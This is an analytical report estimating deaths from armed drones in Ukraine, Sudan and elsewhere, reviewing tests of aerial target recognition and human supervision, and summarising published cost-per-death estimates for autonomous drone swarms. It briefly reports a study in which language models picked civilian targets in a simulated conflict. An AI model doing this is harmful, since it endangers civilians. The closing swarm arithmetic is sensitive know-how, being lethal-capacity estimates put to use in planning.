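Latvia's Constitution Protection Bureau, an intelligence service, estimated in January 2026 that drones cause 70 to 80% of deaths and injuries on both sides of the war in Ukraine (AzVision, *Drones caused 3 out of every 4 Ukraine war casualties*, 2026). Oleksiy Melnyk, a former Ukrainian defence official who now works at a Kyiv think tank, gave the Kyiv Independent (2026) the same range for Russian casualties. Latvia supports Ukraine but has little to gain from a higher or lower percentage. The two estimates may not be independent, because Latvian analysts probably see much of the same Ukrainian data as Melnyk.

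Ukraine's own claims are higher. Its armed forces attributed 96% of 35,351 Russian casualties in March 2026 to drones, according to Al Jazeera's *Russia suffers ‘record’ soldier casualties as Ukraine ups drone production* (2026), and the defence minister at the time, Mykhailo Fedorov, said the ministry had video of every strike. A count based on video favours drones because they carry cameras and mortar shells do not. It would leave out soldiers whom artillery killed out of sight, which would raise the drones' share of the total.

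The defence ministry has also published monthly figures for 1 January to 25 October 2026. Censor.NET's *302,000 Russian troops have been killed or wounded by Defense Forces drones* (2026) reproduces them. The totals for full months range from 26,204 in February to 33,989 in March. The ministry says that its combat software recorded each hit and that Brave1, a state body for defence technology, verified it.

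The series fits other Ukrainian claims fairly well. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, said in May that drones had killed or wounded 156,735 Russians from December 2025 to April 2026. Subtracting the ministry's figures for January to April leaves 33,009 for December. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy had claimed 35,000 killed and wounded for that month, as Kabachynskyi reported in *Ukraine’s Drone Strikes Hit Up to 100,000 Russian Troops in Late 2025* (2026). The General Staff's separate estimate of Russian losses to all weapons was nearly 164,000 for February to June, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s advance in Ukraine slows as casualties per square kilometer rise 3.5-fold* (2026). The ministry's drone figures for those months add up to 151,774, or 93% of that estimate.

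Ukrainian sources can agree with each other and still share an error. Ukraine gives its drone units points for confirmed hits, and units can exchange these points for equipment, so crews have a reason to claim as many hits as they can. Two crews may film strikes on the same man, and a video that ends at impact cannot show whether he lived.

The last problem matters most for a death toll because estimates of the share of casualties who die differ so much that the ministry's 302,000 casualties could include 45,000 deaths or 200,000.

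| Share who die | Where the share comes from | Deaths among 302,000 casualties |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | Civilians hit by short-range drones in Ukraine, 2025 | 45,000 |
| 26% | Ukraine's commander-in-chief, on Russian losses in 2025 | 80,000 |
| 56% | A study in a Ukrainian military outlet, on late 2025 | 169,000 |
| 67% | Euromaidan Press, on June 2026 | 201,000 |

The civilian share is probably too low to apply to soldiers, because ambulances reach towns more easily than trenches and monitors also record light injuries. The second row comes from Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, who put Russian losses in 2025 at 416,550, including about 110,000 dead. Euromaidan Press (2026) objects that his ratio of dead to wounded differs from his own ratio for 2024 and from those of outside research groups, and suggests that two Russians now die for each one wounded.

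The third row comes from a study in ArmyInform's *Russia loses more than it mobilizes* (2026). Its analysts found the traditional ratio of one killed to three wounded as late as spring 2024, after which the ratio of killed to wounded rose steeply. They think drones are a likely cause, because drone crews watch the roads and attack the teams that come for the wounded. According to Bloomberg reporting in Ukrinform's *Russia’s battlefield losses surge in recent weeks due to Ukrainian drones*, European governments have also concluded that Ukrainian drones increased the number of Russians killed. Their conclusion supports the finding that the ratio rose, but doesn't confirm how much.

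One check that doesn't depend on Ukraine is a list of dead Russian soldiers' names, which the BBC's Russian service and the Russian outlet Mediazona compile from obituaries, graves and official notices. By the end of 2025 it had nearly 160,000 names. The two outlets think it covers 45 to 65% of the dead, which implies roughly 245,000 to 355,000 Russian deaths in almost four years.

If half of Russia's casualties in 2025 died, or about 200,000 people, only 45,000 to 155,000 deaths would be left for the previous three years. Russia had 789,000 casualties in those years, according to the Ukrainian figures in Euromaidan Press, so at most one in five would have died, fewer than the traditional one in four. With Syrskyi's figure of 110,000 deaths in 2025, the share for the earlier years is between 17 and 31%, which is much easier to believe. This check is weakest for the end of 2025, when the share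 of dead is supposed to have risen most, because names reach the list months late. Even so, it makes the high estimates for 2025 look doubtful.

### Sudan and other wars

In Sudan, where the army has fought the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces since April 2023, drones now kill most of the civilians whose deaths the UN can verify. allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026) reports the UN Human Rights Office's latest count of at least 2,230 civilians killed from January to October 2026, more than 1,630 of them by drones. Drones caused more than 80% of the deaths in the first half of the year and about 62% from July to October. UN staff documented 39 drone strikes on markets and 16 attacks on healthcare facilities between January and June. The Office expects the real toll to be considerably higher.

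The count for 2025 comes from ACLED, an American organisation that builds a database of violent events from press reports and local partners. NDTV's *Over 1,000 Civilians Died In Sudan Drone Strikes* (2026) reports that ACLED counted at least 2,670 people killed by drones, including both fighters and civilians. ACLED calculated that these deaths had risen by 600% in a year and drone attacks by 81%. This implies that drones killed about 380 people in 2024, and that the average attack killed nearly four times as many people in 2025 as in 2024. That could be because reporters tend to miss small attacks, or because drones struck crowds. In September 2025, for instance, a single drone strike killed 75 people at a mosque in a camp for displaced people, according to an aid group cited in CBS News' *75 killed in Sudan displacement camp by RSF drone strike* (2025).

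Humanity & Inclusion, a charity that campaigns against explosive weapons, reports the opposite trend. It lists 956 civilian deaths from such weapons in Sudan in 2025, down from 2,160 in 2024. Drones are only one of the weapons it covers. Its figure and ACLED's can both be complete only if at least 1,714 of the people in ACLED's count, nearly two-thirds, were fighters. It is more likely that one or both counts missed many deaths. Action on Armed Violence, a London charity, bases its worldwide count of civilian casualties on English-language reports. The Taipei Times (2026) notes that this makes the count too low, because media in one language never cover everything. The method probably misses a larger share of casualties in Darfur than in Kyiv. For Ukraine in 2025, Humanity & Inclusion lists 2,519 deaths from explosive weapons, almost the same as the 2,514 deaths from all violence that UN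 monitors counted.

Counts for other wars are even less complete. The British group Drone Wars UK examined drone strikes by African armed forces in the three years to November 2024, including those in Ethiopia, Mali and Burkina Faso, and found at least 943 civilian deaths in about 50 incidents. In Gaza, Israel has used drones alongside jets and artillery. Humanity & Inclusion lists 12,136 deaths across the Palestinian territories in 2025, but nobody has reliably divided them by weapon. If drones caused a quarter of them, that would add about 3,000 deaths to the all-drone count, more than ACLED recorded in Sudan.

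Aid agencies report the same spread but cannot give a total. In *Civilian Protection in 2026* (2026), the Global Protection Cluster, the network that coordinates protection work in emergencies, names armed drones as a pressing threat in several crises. In *Speed, Scale and Disregard*, a study for the Norwegian Refugee Council, McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard (2026) describe drones as the leading cause of civilian deaths in some of the conflicts they examined.

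### American strikes from 2009 to 2017

Official and independent researchers have counted the people killed in strikes that the United States carried out under President Barack Obama outside its declared war zones, mainly in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. Drones carried out most of the strikes, but both counts include some by other aircraft and missiles.

In July 2016 the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the American intelligence agencies, reported that 473 strikes from January 2009 to the end of 2015 had killed 2,372 to 2,581 combatants and 64 to 116 civilians. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a London newsroom, counted 380 to 801 civilian deaths for the same years, six to seven times as many. A second official release in January 2017 added 53 strikes and one civilian death for 2016. Over Obama's two terms, the Bureau counted 384 to 807 civilian deaths in 563 strikes,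 37 more strikes than the government acknowledged.

The counts differ partly because each side had different evidence. The Bureau used press reports, leaked documents and its own field investigations. American officials said they also had surveillance and intercepted communications, and that militants fed false claims to the local press. But officials watching from above could easily miss a body under a collapsed house, and they could seldom visit the site or question the family.

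The two sides also disagreed about who was a civilian. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the administration counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants unless later intelligence showed otherwise. The administration denied this in its 2016 release. The dispute greatly affects the count of civilian deaths, but it matters less for the total killed by drones, which includes both civilians and militants.

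In 2019 President Donald Trump cancelled the order requiring annual figures, so there is no comparable official series for later years. A government has reason to undercount the civilians it kills, as the United States probably did, and to overcount the enemy soldiers it kills, as Ukraine may be doing.

### Armed groups, gangs and police

Armed groups began with hobby drones. In October 2016, a small Islamic State drone killed two Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq when it exploded while they were examining it. The group later dropped grenades from quadcopters during the battle for Mosul, but there is no reliable count of the people it killed that way.

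Criminal groups have also started killing people with drones. In Colombia, a grenade dropped from a drone killed a ten-year-old boy on a football pitch in the village of El Plateado in July 2024. The government called it the country's first death from a drone attack. In August 2025 an attack on a police helicopter in Antioquia killed 13 officers, and the authorities blamed a drone. The Mexican army acknowledged in 2024 that bombs from cartel drones had killed some of its soldiers, but gave no number. Cartels also use drones against each other and against villages in the mountains of Michoacán, where deaths may go unreported because witnesses have good reasons not to talk to officials.

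Police have killed with robots far less often. In July 2016, police in Dallas used a remotely controlled bomb-disposal robot to kill a gunman who had shot dead five officers. His death belongs in the all-drone count because the robot was an armed uncrewed vehicle. San Francisco's city government voted in 2022 to let its police use robots to kill, but reversed the decision a week later after protests.

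Haiti is the exception. A government task force began attacking gangs in Port-au-Prince with explosive drones in March 2025, and by the middle of that year a Haitian human rights network had reported around 300 deaths. In September, a drone aimed at a suspected gang leader killed at least eight children in the Cité Soleil district. In a few months, Haiti's security forces killed more people with drones than were killed in all the other cases in this group with published counts, which shows how quickly the smallest category could grow.

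### Deaths with no clear cause

Many deaths have no recorded cause, or have more than one. A mine may cripple a soldier before a drone kills him. A drone may also find a soldier and correct the gunners' aim before artillery kills him. A loose claim that drones "caused" a casualty could include that death, but the all-drone count should not. Bodies often lie between the lines for months, and the people who recover them may be unable to tell whether a drone's warhead or a mortar shell caused the death.

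In cities, falling wreckage makes it hard to attribute deaths to a weapon. UA.News reports that debris from a Russian drone set fire to a gas station in Khmelnytskyi district and lightly injured two people. If they had died, a count by weapon would have attributed their deaths to the drone, though Ukrainian defenders may have brought it down there. Fragments of the defenders' missiles also fall on houses, and families and reporters at the scene can't easily tell them from parts of the drone.

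A copying error can distort a count more than all of this. In the UN Secretary-General's report on civilians in the wars of 2025, United Nations (2026), the marker for footnote 4 comes directly before the number of civilians killed in Russia, which is 253. Plain text versions therefore read "4 253", which a careless reader could take for 4,253 deaths.

### A range for 2025

The latest year with full-year figures for both Ukraine and Sudan is 2025. Combining them requires several assumptions, and those about Russian soldiers affect the total far more than the others.

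The low estimate of 77,000 is 70%, the bottom of the Latvian range, of Syrskyi's figure of 110,000 Russian dead. The high estimate is about 160,000, if just under half of the 418,000 Russian casualties died and drones caused 80% of those deaths. The share of casualties who died would average just under half in 2025 if it rose steadily from a quarter in spring 2024 to 56% at the end of 2025.

Ukraine's losses are even less certain, because it publishes little about them. Zelenskyy, who has an obvious reason to keep the number low, said in early 2026 that 55,000 Ukrainian soldiers had died since the invasion, or about 14,000 a year. If drones caused 70% of those deaths, they killed about 10,000 soldiers a year. CSIS's *Russia's Grinding War in Ukraine* puts Russian casualties at nearly 1.2 million and projects a total of 2 million for both sides by spring 2026, which implies that Ukraine has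 had about half as many as Russia. At that ratio, Ukraine had 209,000 casualties in 2025. If a quarter of these soldiers died, and drones caused 80% of the deaths, drones killed about 42,000 Ukrainian soldiers that year.

| Group | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Russian soldiers | 77,000 | 160,000 |
| Ukrainian soldiers | 10,000 | 42,000 |
| Civilians in Ukraine | 577 | 1,259 |
| Civilians in Russia | 0 | 253 |
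| Sudan, fighters and civilians | 2,670 | 2,670 |
| Everywhere else | 0 | 5,000 |
| **Total, rounded** | **90,000** | **210,000** |

For the rest of the world, the lower figure of zero is certainly an underestimate, because Haiti alone had hundreds of drone deaths, and the upper figure of 5,000 is an allowance not based on any measurement. Neither affects the total much, since doubling the 5,000 would raise the top of the range by only about 2%, and soldiers in a single war make up about 96% of the total at either end.

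Armed drones probably killed between 90,000 and 210,000 people in 2025, and the lower half of that range is more likely because it fits the list of Russian names better. The total could be below 90,000 if the Ukrainian military has inflated Russian losses, or above 210,000 if the share of Ukrainian casualties who died rose as steeply as some analysts think Russia's did. A ceasefire in Ukraine would cut the annual figure to a few thousand almost at once, so 2025 is a poor guide to an ordinary year.

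Under the strict count, no specific number of deaths is documented for 2025. The five possible deaths near Bakhmut and in Zaporizhzhia happened in other years. McAvoy and colleagues' survey of several wars mentions "at least one case" of a drone apparently selecting a target without human oversight. The real number for 2025 could be zero or in the hundreds.

The broad count is certainly larger, because both armies in Ukraine routinely use terminal guidance. Each 1% of the year's drone deaths in which software completed the attack would add 900 to 2,100 people to the broad count. Nobody has published the actual percentage. Ukraine could probably estimate it for its own strikes, since its crews know which mode they flew in and submit a video of every hit. However, the ministry releases only monthly totals.

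## Tests of target recognition and human supervision

The death counts include too few attacks in which a machine clearly chose the target to show whether autonomous weapons would kill fewer civilians than people do. Tests offer indirect evidence. Engineers have measured how well software recognises people and vehicles in aerial pictures, and political scientists have measured how often people follow a machine's mistakes. Whether autonomous weapons would kill fewer civilians seems to depend mostly on where an army uses them. A drone that attacks tanks on an empty plain would endanger few civilians even with mediocre software, but one that attacks fighters in a town would probably kill more civilians per attack than a careful pilot would.

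### Arkin's case for machines without fear or anger

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), the American roboticist Ronald Arkin makes the best-known argument that machines could do better. He expects robots to behave better in battle than soldiers do, though not perfectly, and gives six reasons. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it can't identify someone. It can carry sensors that people lack, such as radar that sees through walls. Its designers can leave out fear and anger. People under stress tend to twist new information to fit what they already expect, which a robot need not do. It can combine data from many sources faster than a person can. A robot that serves alongside soldiers could also report their crimes, which might deter soldiers from committing them.

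Arkin supports his low opinion of human conduct with a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated noncombatants by needlessly damaging property or by hitting or kicking someone. About 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents, and 55% of soldiers and 40% of marines agreed that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as those with low levels.

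The survey asked about attitudes and lesser abuses, so it does not provide a rate of unlawful killing that a robot would have to beat. It also describes troops on the ground, while the alternative to an autonomous drone is usually a drone with a pilot. That pilot already has the first of Arkin's advantages, since waiting a little longer risks only the drone. Arkin could reply that distance creates a different problem. He worries that killing from far away numbs people to what they are doing, and he cites reports of abuses involving human-operated Predator and Reaper drones.

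A more serious difficulty is that many civilians are killed deliberately. Arkin lists genocide, revenge, punishment and military usefulness among the motives, and he notes that such thinking is alien to artificial intelligence. But a commander who wants to punish a town can set its market as the search area, and a machine that feels no anger also feels none of the reluctance that makes some soldiers refuse. In Zaporizhzhia, it was people who chose a gas station as the target. Arkin wants software that would block unlawful attacks, but he acknowledges that armed forces may not want a robot that can refuse an order.

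In a later essay, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he describes his laboratory's work, which the US Army partly funded, as "baby-steps" towards robots that obey the law at least as well as soldiers do. This work included a prototype tested in simulation. He expects machines to outperform soldiers in narrow, well-defined situations, but "not soon and not easily". He considers calls for an outright ban premature, but supports a moratorium until the weapons can meet international standards.

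Software does not follow the law merely because it has no emotions. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), researchers let publicly available language models choose targets in a simulated conflict. Every model chose some civilian targets, and the rate rose as the simulation went on. These were general-purpose models in a command role, not the vision software that guides a drone, and the result doesn't show that human officers would have chosen better. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) argues that any gain in precision from a drone depends on whether its software can sort potential targets into categories, and engineers can test that directly.

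### Finding people and vehicles from the air

One of the public tests closest to a military setting comes from a group of European defence companies and research institutes. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of publicly available object detectors on 3,316 video frames from military sites in France and Norway. Annotators had marked 5,414 appearances of a person and 5,269 of a vehicle in the frames. Trees and rain hid some of these people and vehicles.

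The researchers scored each detector by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100% and rises as a detector finds more of the real objects and raises fewer false alarms. A detection counts only if the software's box around the object overlaps enough with one drawn by a person. The best score on the aerial frames was 27.1%. When the researchers also used stricter overlap requirements, no detector passed 10% on small objects in those frames, meaning objects that cover less area than a square of 32 by 32 pixels.

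The software sometimes found a tank but left the gun barrel outside the box, which lowered its score but would matter little to anyone aiming at the tank. A score of 27.1% therefore does not mean that it missed 73% of the targets. The detectors had also received no training on military footage. When the researchers gave one of them extra training on civilian drone pictures from Chinese cities, its score on views from the air rose from 17.5% to 27.1%, while its score on views from the ground fell from 26.9% to 18.9%. An army with a large archive of its own drone video, as Ukraine has, could probably do much better.

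Older work found a similar gap between views from the ground and from the air. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), a survey of a decade of research, reports that one widely used detector lost 30% of its performance and another lost 50% when moved from ground-level to aerial pictures. Both are old designs, but the best untrained model in the European test still scored 29.7% from the ground and only 18.7% from the air. The locations may explain part of that difference, because all the aerial frames came from France and all the ground frames from Norway.

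Identifying a vehicle's type is easier when someone has already found the vehicle in the image. Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, cut 289 pictures of vehicles out of three public videos from Ukraine and had a general image model classify each one, for example as a military truck or a self-propelled gun. The model was right 81% of the time on one video, 88% on another and 45% on the third. They attribute the difference to video quality. The model may have seen these videos in training, which would inflate its accuracy. An army that tested it only on the two clearer videos would expect about twice the accuracy it achieved on the third.

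Camouflage causes a similar problem. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) tests software on seven types of military vehicle under branches, netting and special coverings. The vehicles remain easy to find in its close-up pictures, and the main difficulty is telling similar types apart. A drone that identifies the type correctly may still be unable to tell which side the vehicle belongs to, because both armies in Ukraine use T-72 tanks.

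#### People in the dark and from higher up

Rescue teams also use drones to look for people, and their software has an easier job than a weapon's because lost hikers don't try to hide. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar, 2026) tested three such detectors on daylight pictures that had been artificially darkened or otherwise degraded. With the light cut to about one twenty-third of its original level, none of the three found anyone in either of two collections of pictures. In 300 real night pictures from drones, the software found 2 of 759 people. Extra training on darkened pictures recovered 6 to 19 percentage points in the artificial darkness, but the improvement did not carry over to the real night pictures.

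A drone that cannot detect people in the dark will not attack anyone on foot, but if it is hunting vehicles, it may strike a truck without detecting the family standing beside it. Many military drones have thermal cameras, which sense heat and would avoid much of this problem. For this reason, Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026) made separate thermal, night-vision, grey-scale and obscured sets of pictures in *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*. But body heat alone does not show whether someone is a soldier or a civilian.

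A drone's height also affects recognition. *Rethinking Air-Ground Collaboration* (2026) tested software that matches a target in a drone's view with the same target in a picture taken from the ground. The software's first choice was correct 36.0% of the time when the drone was at 10 metres and 15.9% at 15 metres. Anyone who claims that a drone can hunt down a particular person from a photograph would have to explain how it could overcome this drop in accuracy.

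#### Military status

None of these tests measures whether the software can identify whom it may lawfully attack. Liezenga and colleagues put tanks and family cars in a single "vehicle" class and note that a human operator would have to judge how threatening each one was. No published test appears to measure whether software can distinguish combatants from civilians in aerial images. A detector can look for a rifle or a uniform, but from the air a rifle may be only a few pixels long and hard to distinguish from a spade. Uniforms are unreliable evidence because some fighters don't wear them and some civilians wear old army jackets.

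Software also tends to do worse in places its developers did not have in mind. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that learned its targets in forests and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Another example is a weapon that developers trained on many landscapes but checked only in temperate Europe. They may keep adjusting it until it does well there, and so make it worse in the tropics. These examples rest on how such software generally behaves, not on new measurements of weapons, but they are consistent with the sharp drops in the tests above.

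### Tests that remain unpublished

The European test used footage that only project members can see. This kept the footage out of the detectors' training data but prevents outsiders from repeating the test. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) tested nine image models on 18 kinds of partly hidden military vehicle, also using a private collection of images.

Trials by armies and manufacturers would give the most useful results. They could show how often a Kargu-2, Lancet, Molniya or V2U locks on to the wrong object, and at what range and in what weather, but no such error rates appear to be public. The Pentagon's directive requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons but does not require the results to be published. Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that no binding standard governs how countries validate these systems.

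Armies have a good reason for secrecy, since an enemy who knew that a detector missed targets under netting would use more netting. Secrecy also hides embarrassing results. The best military software is probably better than the public tests suggest, but outsiders can't say by how much, or whether it is better at telling people apart or only at finding tanks.

### How a small error rate can kill many civilians

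Suppose a system searches a town of 10,000 people, of whom 200 are combatants. It correctly flags 95% of the combatants as targets and wrongly flags 2% of the civilians. These rates are far better than one would expect from the public tests of aerial detection. The system flags 190 combatants (95% of 200) and 196 civilians (2% of 9,800), so slightly more than half of the people it flags are civilians.

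This happens because civilians outnumber combatants 49 to one, so a small share of civilians can equal nearly all the combatants in number. If engineers cut the false-alarm rate to 0.2%, about 20 of the people the system selects are civilians, or 9%. The same software gives very different results in other places, as the table shows for groups of 10,000 people.

| Place | Combatants present | False-alarm rate | Combatants selected | Civilians selected | Civilian share of those selected |
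|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town with a few fighters | 20 | 2% | 19 | 200 | 91% |
| Town in the example | 200 | 2% | 190 | 196 | 51% |
| Same town, better software | 200 | 0.2% | 190 | 20 | 9% |
| Front line that most civilians have left | 9,800 | 2% | 9,310 | 4 | Under 0.1% |

A manufacturer could therefore test a drone honestly at the front, find that almost everyone it selected was a soldier, and sell it to a government that uses it in a city. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 0.2%, testers would also have to show the system about 1,500 civilians without a false alarm. Those civilians would have to resemble the ones in the war, including farmers with long tools and hunters with guns.

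The figures cover a single search. If ten drones searched the town independently and each wrongly flagged 2% of civilians at random, about 1,800 civilians would be flagged by at least one drone. The real number would be lower, because similar software tends to make the same mistake about the same person. The number of people selected is also not a count of deaths, because an army would need at least 386 single-use drones to attack everyone selected in the first search, and some drones would miss.

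Human pilots also make mistakes, and some attack civilians on purpose. Their record in Ukraine gives a rough idea of how accurate software would have to be to match them. By the 2025 estimates above, civilians made up roughly 1 to 5% of the Ukrainians whom drones killed near the front, and people chose the target in nearly all of these attacks, as far as anyone can tell. Software in the example town would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% to keep civilians to 5% of the people it selected. The comparison favours the pilots because they mostly flew over a front that many civilians had left, and they might do much worse in a crowded town.

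#### Surrender and injury

The example treats "combatant" as a fixed label, but the law protects soldiers who surrender or whose wounds put them out of the fight. Suppose 20 of the town's 200 combatants are in one of these groups. A system that flags 95% of combatants would flag about 19 of them. An engineer would record these as correct identifications, but attacking any of those soldiers would be unlawful.

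It is hard to tell from the air whether someone is out of the fight, because a soldier on the ground may be wounded, asleep, hiding or aiming. *ATRACT* (Ahmad, Pina and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps medics judge the condition of their own casualties by combining drone video with data on heart rate, breathing and movement from sensors on the soldier's body. The system leaves the judgement to a medic. A drone hunting enemy soldiers has only the video. Surrendering to a drone is also difficult, because the soldier may not know which gestures the software recognises, if any.

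A remote pilot sees the same video and may also miss a surrender, or ignore it. But a pilot can recognise a gesture no one planned for, such as a white shirt on a stick, and can guide a surrendering man towards friendly lines. Software will probably be able to recognise the common gestures eventually. Enemy soldiers will then have reason to fake them, and developers will have to decide how often the drone should hold fire when it detects one.

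### People who check the machine

Armed forces often propose having a person check the machine's choices. In the example town, a supervisor who caught nine in ten false alarms would cut the number of civilians targeted from 196 to about 20, the same reduction as a tenfold improvement in the software. A supervisor who caught half would leave 98. Researchers use the term "automation bias" for relying on a machine more than its accuracy justifies, and "algorithm aversion" for rejecting a machine that is more reliable than the person using it.

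*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested target recognition and human supervision in a survey of about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants learned to tell their own side's aircraft from the enemy's by features such as the shape of the tail, and practised five times. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft, with part of the picture hidden. After most answers, they received advice supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answers. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

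People changed their answer after 23% of the recommendations. With AI advice, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, a peak of 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people become overconfident in AI when they know a little about it, then learn its limits as they learn more.

Half of the advice was correct, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. In practice, participants identified an average of 2.65 out of five aircraft correctly, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing, and people who find a task that hard have good reason to take advice. The experiment therefore shows fairly well who takes an AI's advice, but is less useful for judging who relies on it too much.

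#### Cadets and civilians

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. When the AI was wrong in the easier rounds, where participants could check its advice against the picture, cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the civilians. These estimates are adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI.

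Both figures probably understate how easily wrong advice misleads people, because they seem to include rounds in which the participant's first answer was already wrong. During practice, cadets were right 77% of the time and civilians 52%. If their first answers in the test were as accurate, cadets abandoned a correct answer about 11% of the time when given wrong advice, and civilians about 35%.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in 44 to 45% of the easier rounds with AI advice, and concludes that aversion is much more common than bias. This result is less convincing because the total appears to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of every nine rounds, about 524 easy rounds would include advice, close to the paper's total of 516. A cadet who kept their first answer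 would therefore count as rejecting the advice even when they agreed with it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in a first answer.

Training may well explain why cadets did better, but the groups also differed in other ways. The civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI tools had spread widely. The cadets were also volunteers who received a little course credit. The cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the researchers described the source as extensively tested, against 4.6% otherwise, though the advice was equally likely to be wrong either way. Relying more on a tested source is sensible if the description is true, but an army that oversells a weapon to its operators would make them worse at supervising it.

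### The Patriot and the Vincennes

Human supervision failed in combat during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in separate incidents, killing the three people aboard. The Patriot system misidentified a British Tornado as a missile aimed at a battery's radar, and an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures in which the automated tracking and the equipment for telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones both went wrong, and established practice favoured the automated settings.

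The Patriot crews faced the same imbalance as the system in the example town. Coalition aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties in the invasion, while Iraq fired at most a few dozen missiles. Even if the Patriot very rarely mistook an aircraft for a missile, its false alarms could approach the number of real missiles. A supervisor who had seen the system work well in training and expected to die if a missile got through had little reason to doubt the system in the short time available.

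In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. By Kahn and colleagues' account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, and the crew overrode it under extreme stress. Arkin cites the case as an example of people fitting new information to what they expect. It is good evidence for his view that a machine can be right when frightened people are wrong. But Aegis and the Patriot were tracking objects in the sky by radar, which is much simpler than judging who is a fighter in a street.

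### What laboratory tasks leave out

A drone supervisor may have to make lethal decisions after 30 hours awake, and a survey does not reproduce those conditions. The participants judged ten pictures, while a supervisor may watch a screen through a long shift in which nearly every alert is correct. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier experiments that found more automation bias when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The AI in the aircraft experiments was wrong half the time, so people who supervise a consistently accurate system may be less alert than the participants were.

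The experiments also tested only one way of supervising, in which participants chose whether to follow advice. They did not test whether a human on the loop would fail to intervene while a machine acted on its own. The results therefore apply better to an operator who approves each strike. Even then, an army's procedures may matter more than the operator's psychology if they tell the operator to approve whatever the system recommends.

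Picture tests don't account for enemies who adapt, for example by putting up decoys, driving civilian cars or learning which coverings confuse the software. But they may also understate how well a drone recognises a target it is flying towards, because the target grows on the screen as the drone approaches. In the European test, the detectors did best on people who filled an area of at least 96 by 96 pixels, with the best scores above 60% even under the strict overlap rules. A fast drone may get such a view only a second or two before it reaches the target.

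A better test of Arkin's claim would show the same combat footage to drone pilots and to software, give both the same time limit, and compare whom each would attack. The footage would need to include civilians, wounded soldiers and people trying to surrender, and the researchers would need to know who was who. Ukraine's archive of strike videos could supply much of the footage, though nobody has established who the people in many of the videos were.

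## Calculations of how many people drone swarms could kill

Several scientists have tried to work out how many people a large force of cheap autonomous drones could kill if someone turned it on a population. Their answers run from a thousand people to everyone on Earth, but nearly all of them rest on the same short calculation:

- deaths = number of drones × share of drones that kill someone
- number of drones = budget ÷ cost of one drone

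A government that spends $1 million on $500 drones gets 2,000 of them. If 5% of the drones kill one person each, 100 people die, at a cost of $10,000 per death. If 50% do, 1,000 people die, at $1,000 per death.

The share of drones that kill someone is the hardest number to estimate because it depends on four steps. The drone has to work, arrive, find a person and kill them. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, 41% of the drones kill someone, but if each succeeds 50% of the time, only 6% do.

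Writers usually call these forces swarms, although the arithmetic doesn't require the drones to coordinate. Coordination would matter in a very large attack. If there were as many drones as people and each drone picked a target at random, about 37% of the people would survive even if every drone worked perfectly, because many drones would pick the same targets as other drones.

### The published calculations

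The best-known figure comes from *Slaughterbots*, a fictional short film released in November 2017 by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from technology. The film shows palm-sized drones that recognise people and kill them. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, recounts that the drones' fictional manufacturer claims $25 million of them can wipe out half a city. That works out at $50 per death for a city of a million people and $500 for a city of 100,000.

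In *The one job that will disappear by 2062*, an excerpt from one of his books, the Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh imagines an attack on New York with 10,000 drones. If one in ten worked, a thousand people would die, and if half worked, 5,000 would. He argues that the drones could be quite unreliable and still kill as many people as the attacks of 11 September 2001.

In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who works with the Future of Life Institute, estimates the cost per death of a drone attack. He assumes that mass-produced drones cost $100 each and that half of them kill one person each, which comes to $200 per death, and he doubles this to $400 to cover delivery. At that rate, killing 100,000 people would take 200,000 drones and cost $40 million. Aguirre compares this with a nuclear strike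 on San Francisco, which he says would kill about 200,000 people with a warhead costing tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. The cost per death is similar, but a nuclear programme also costs billions to develop.

Aguirre's $100 is a guess about the near future. Even Russia's cheap Molniya cost about $300 at first.

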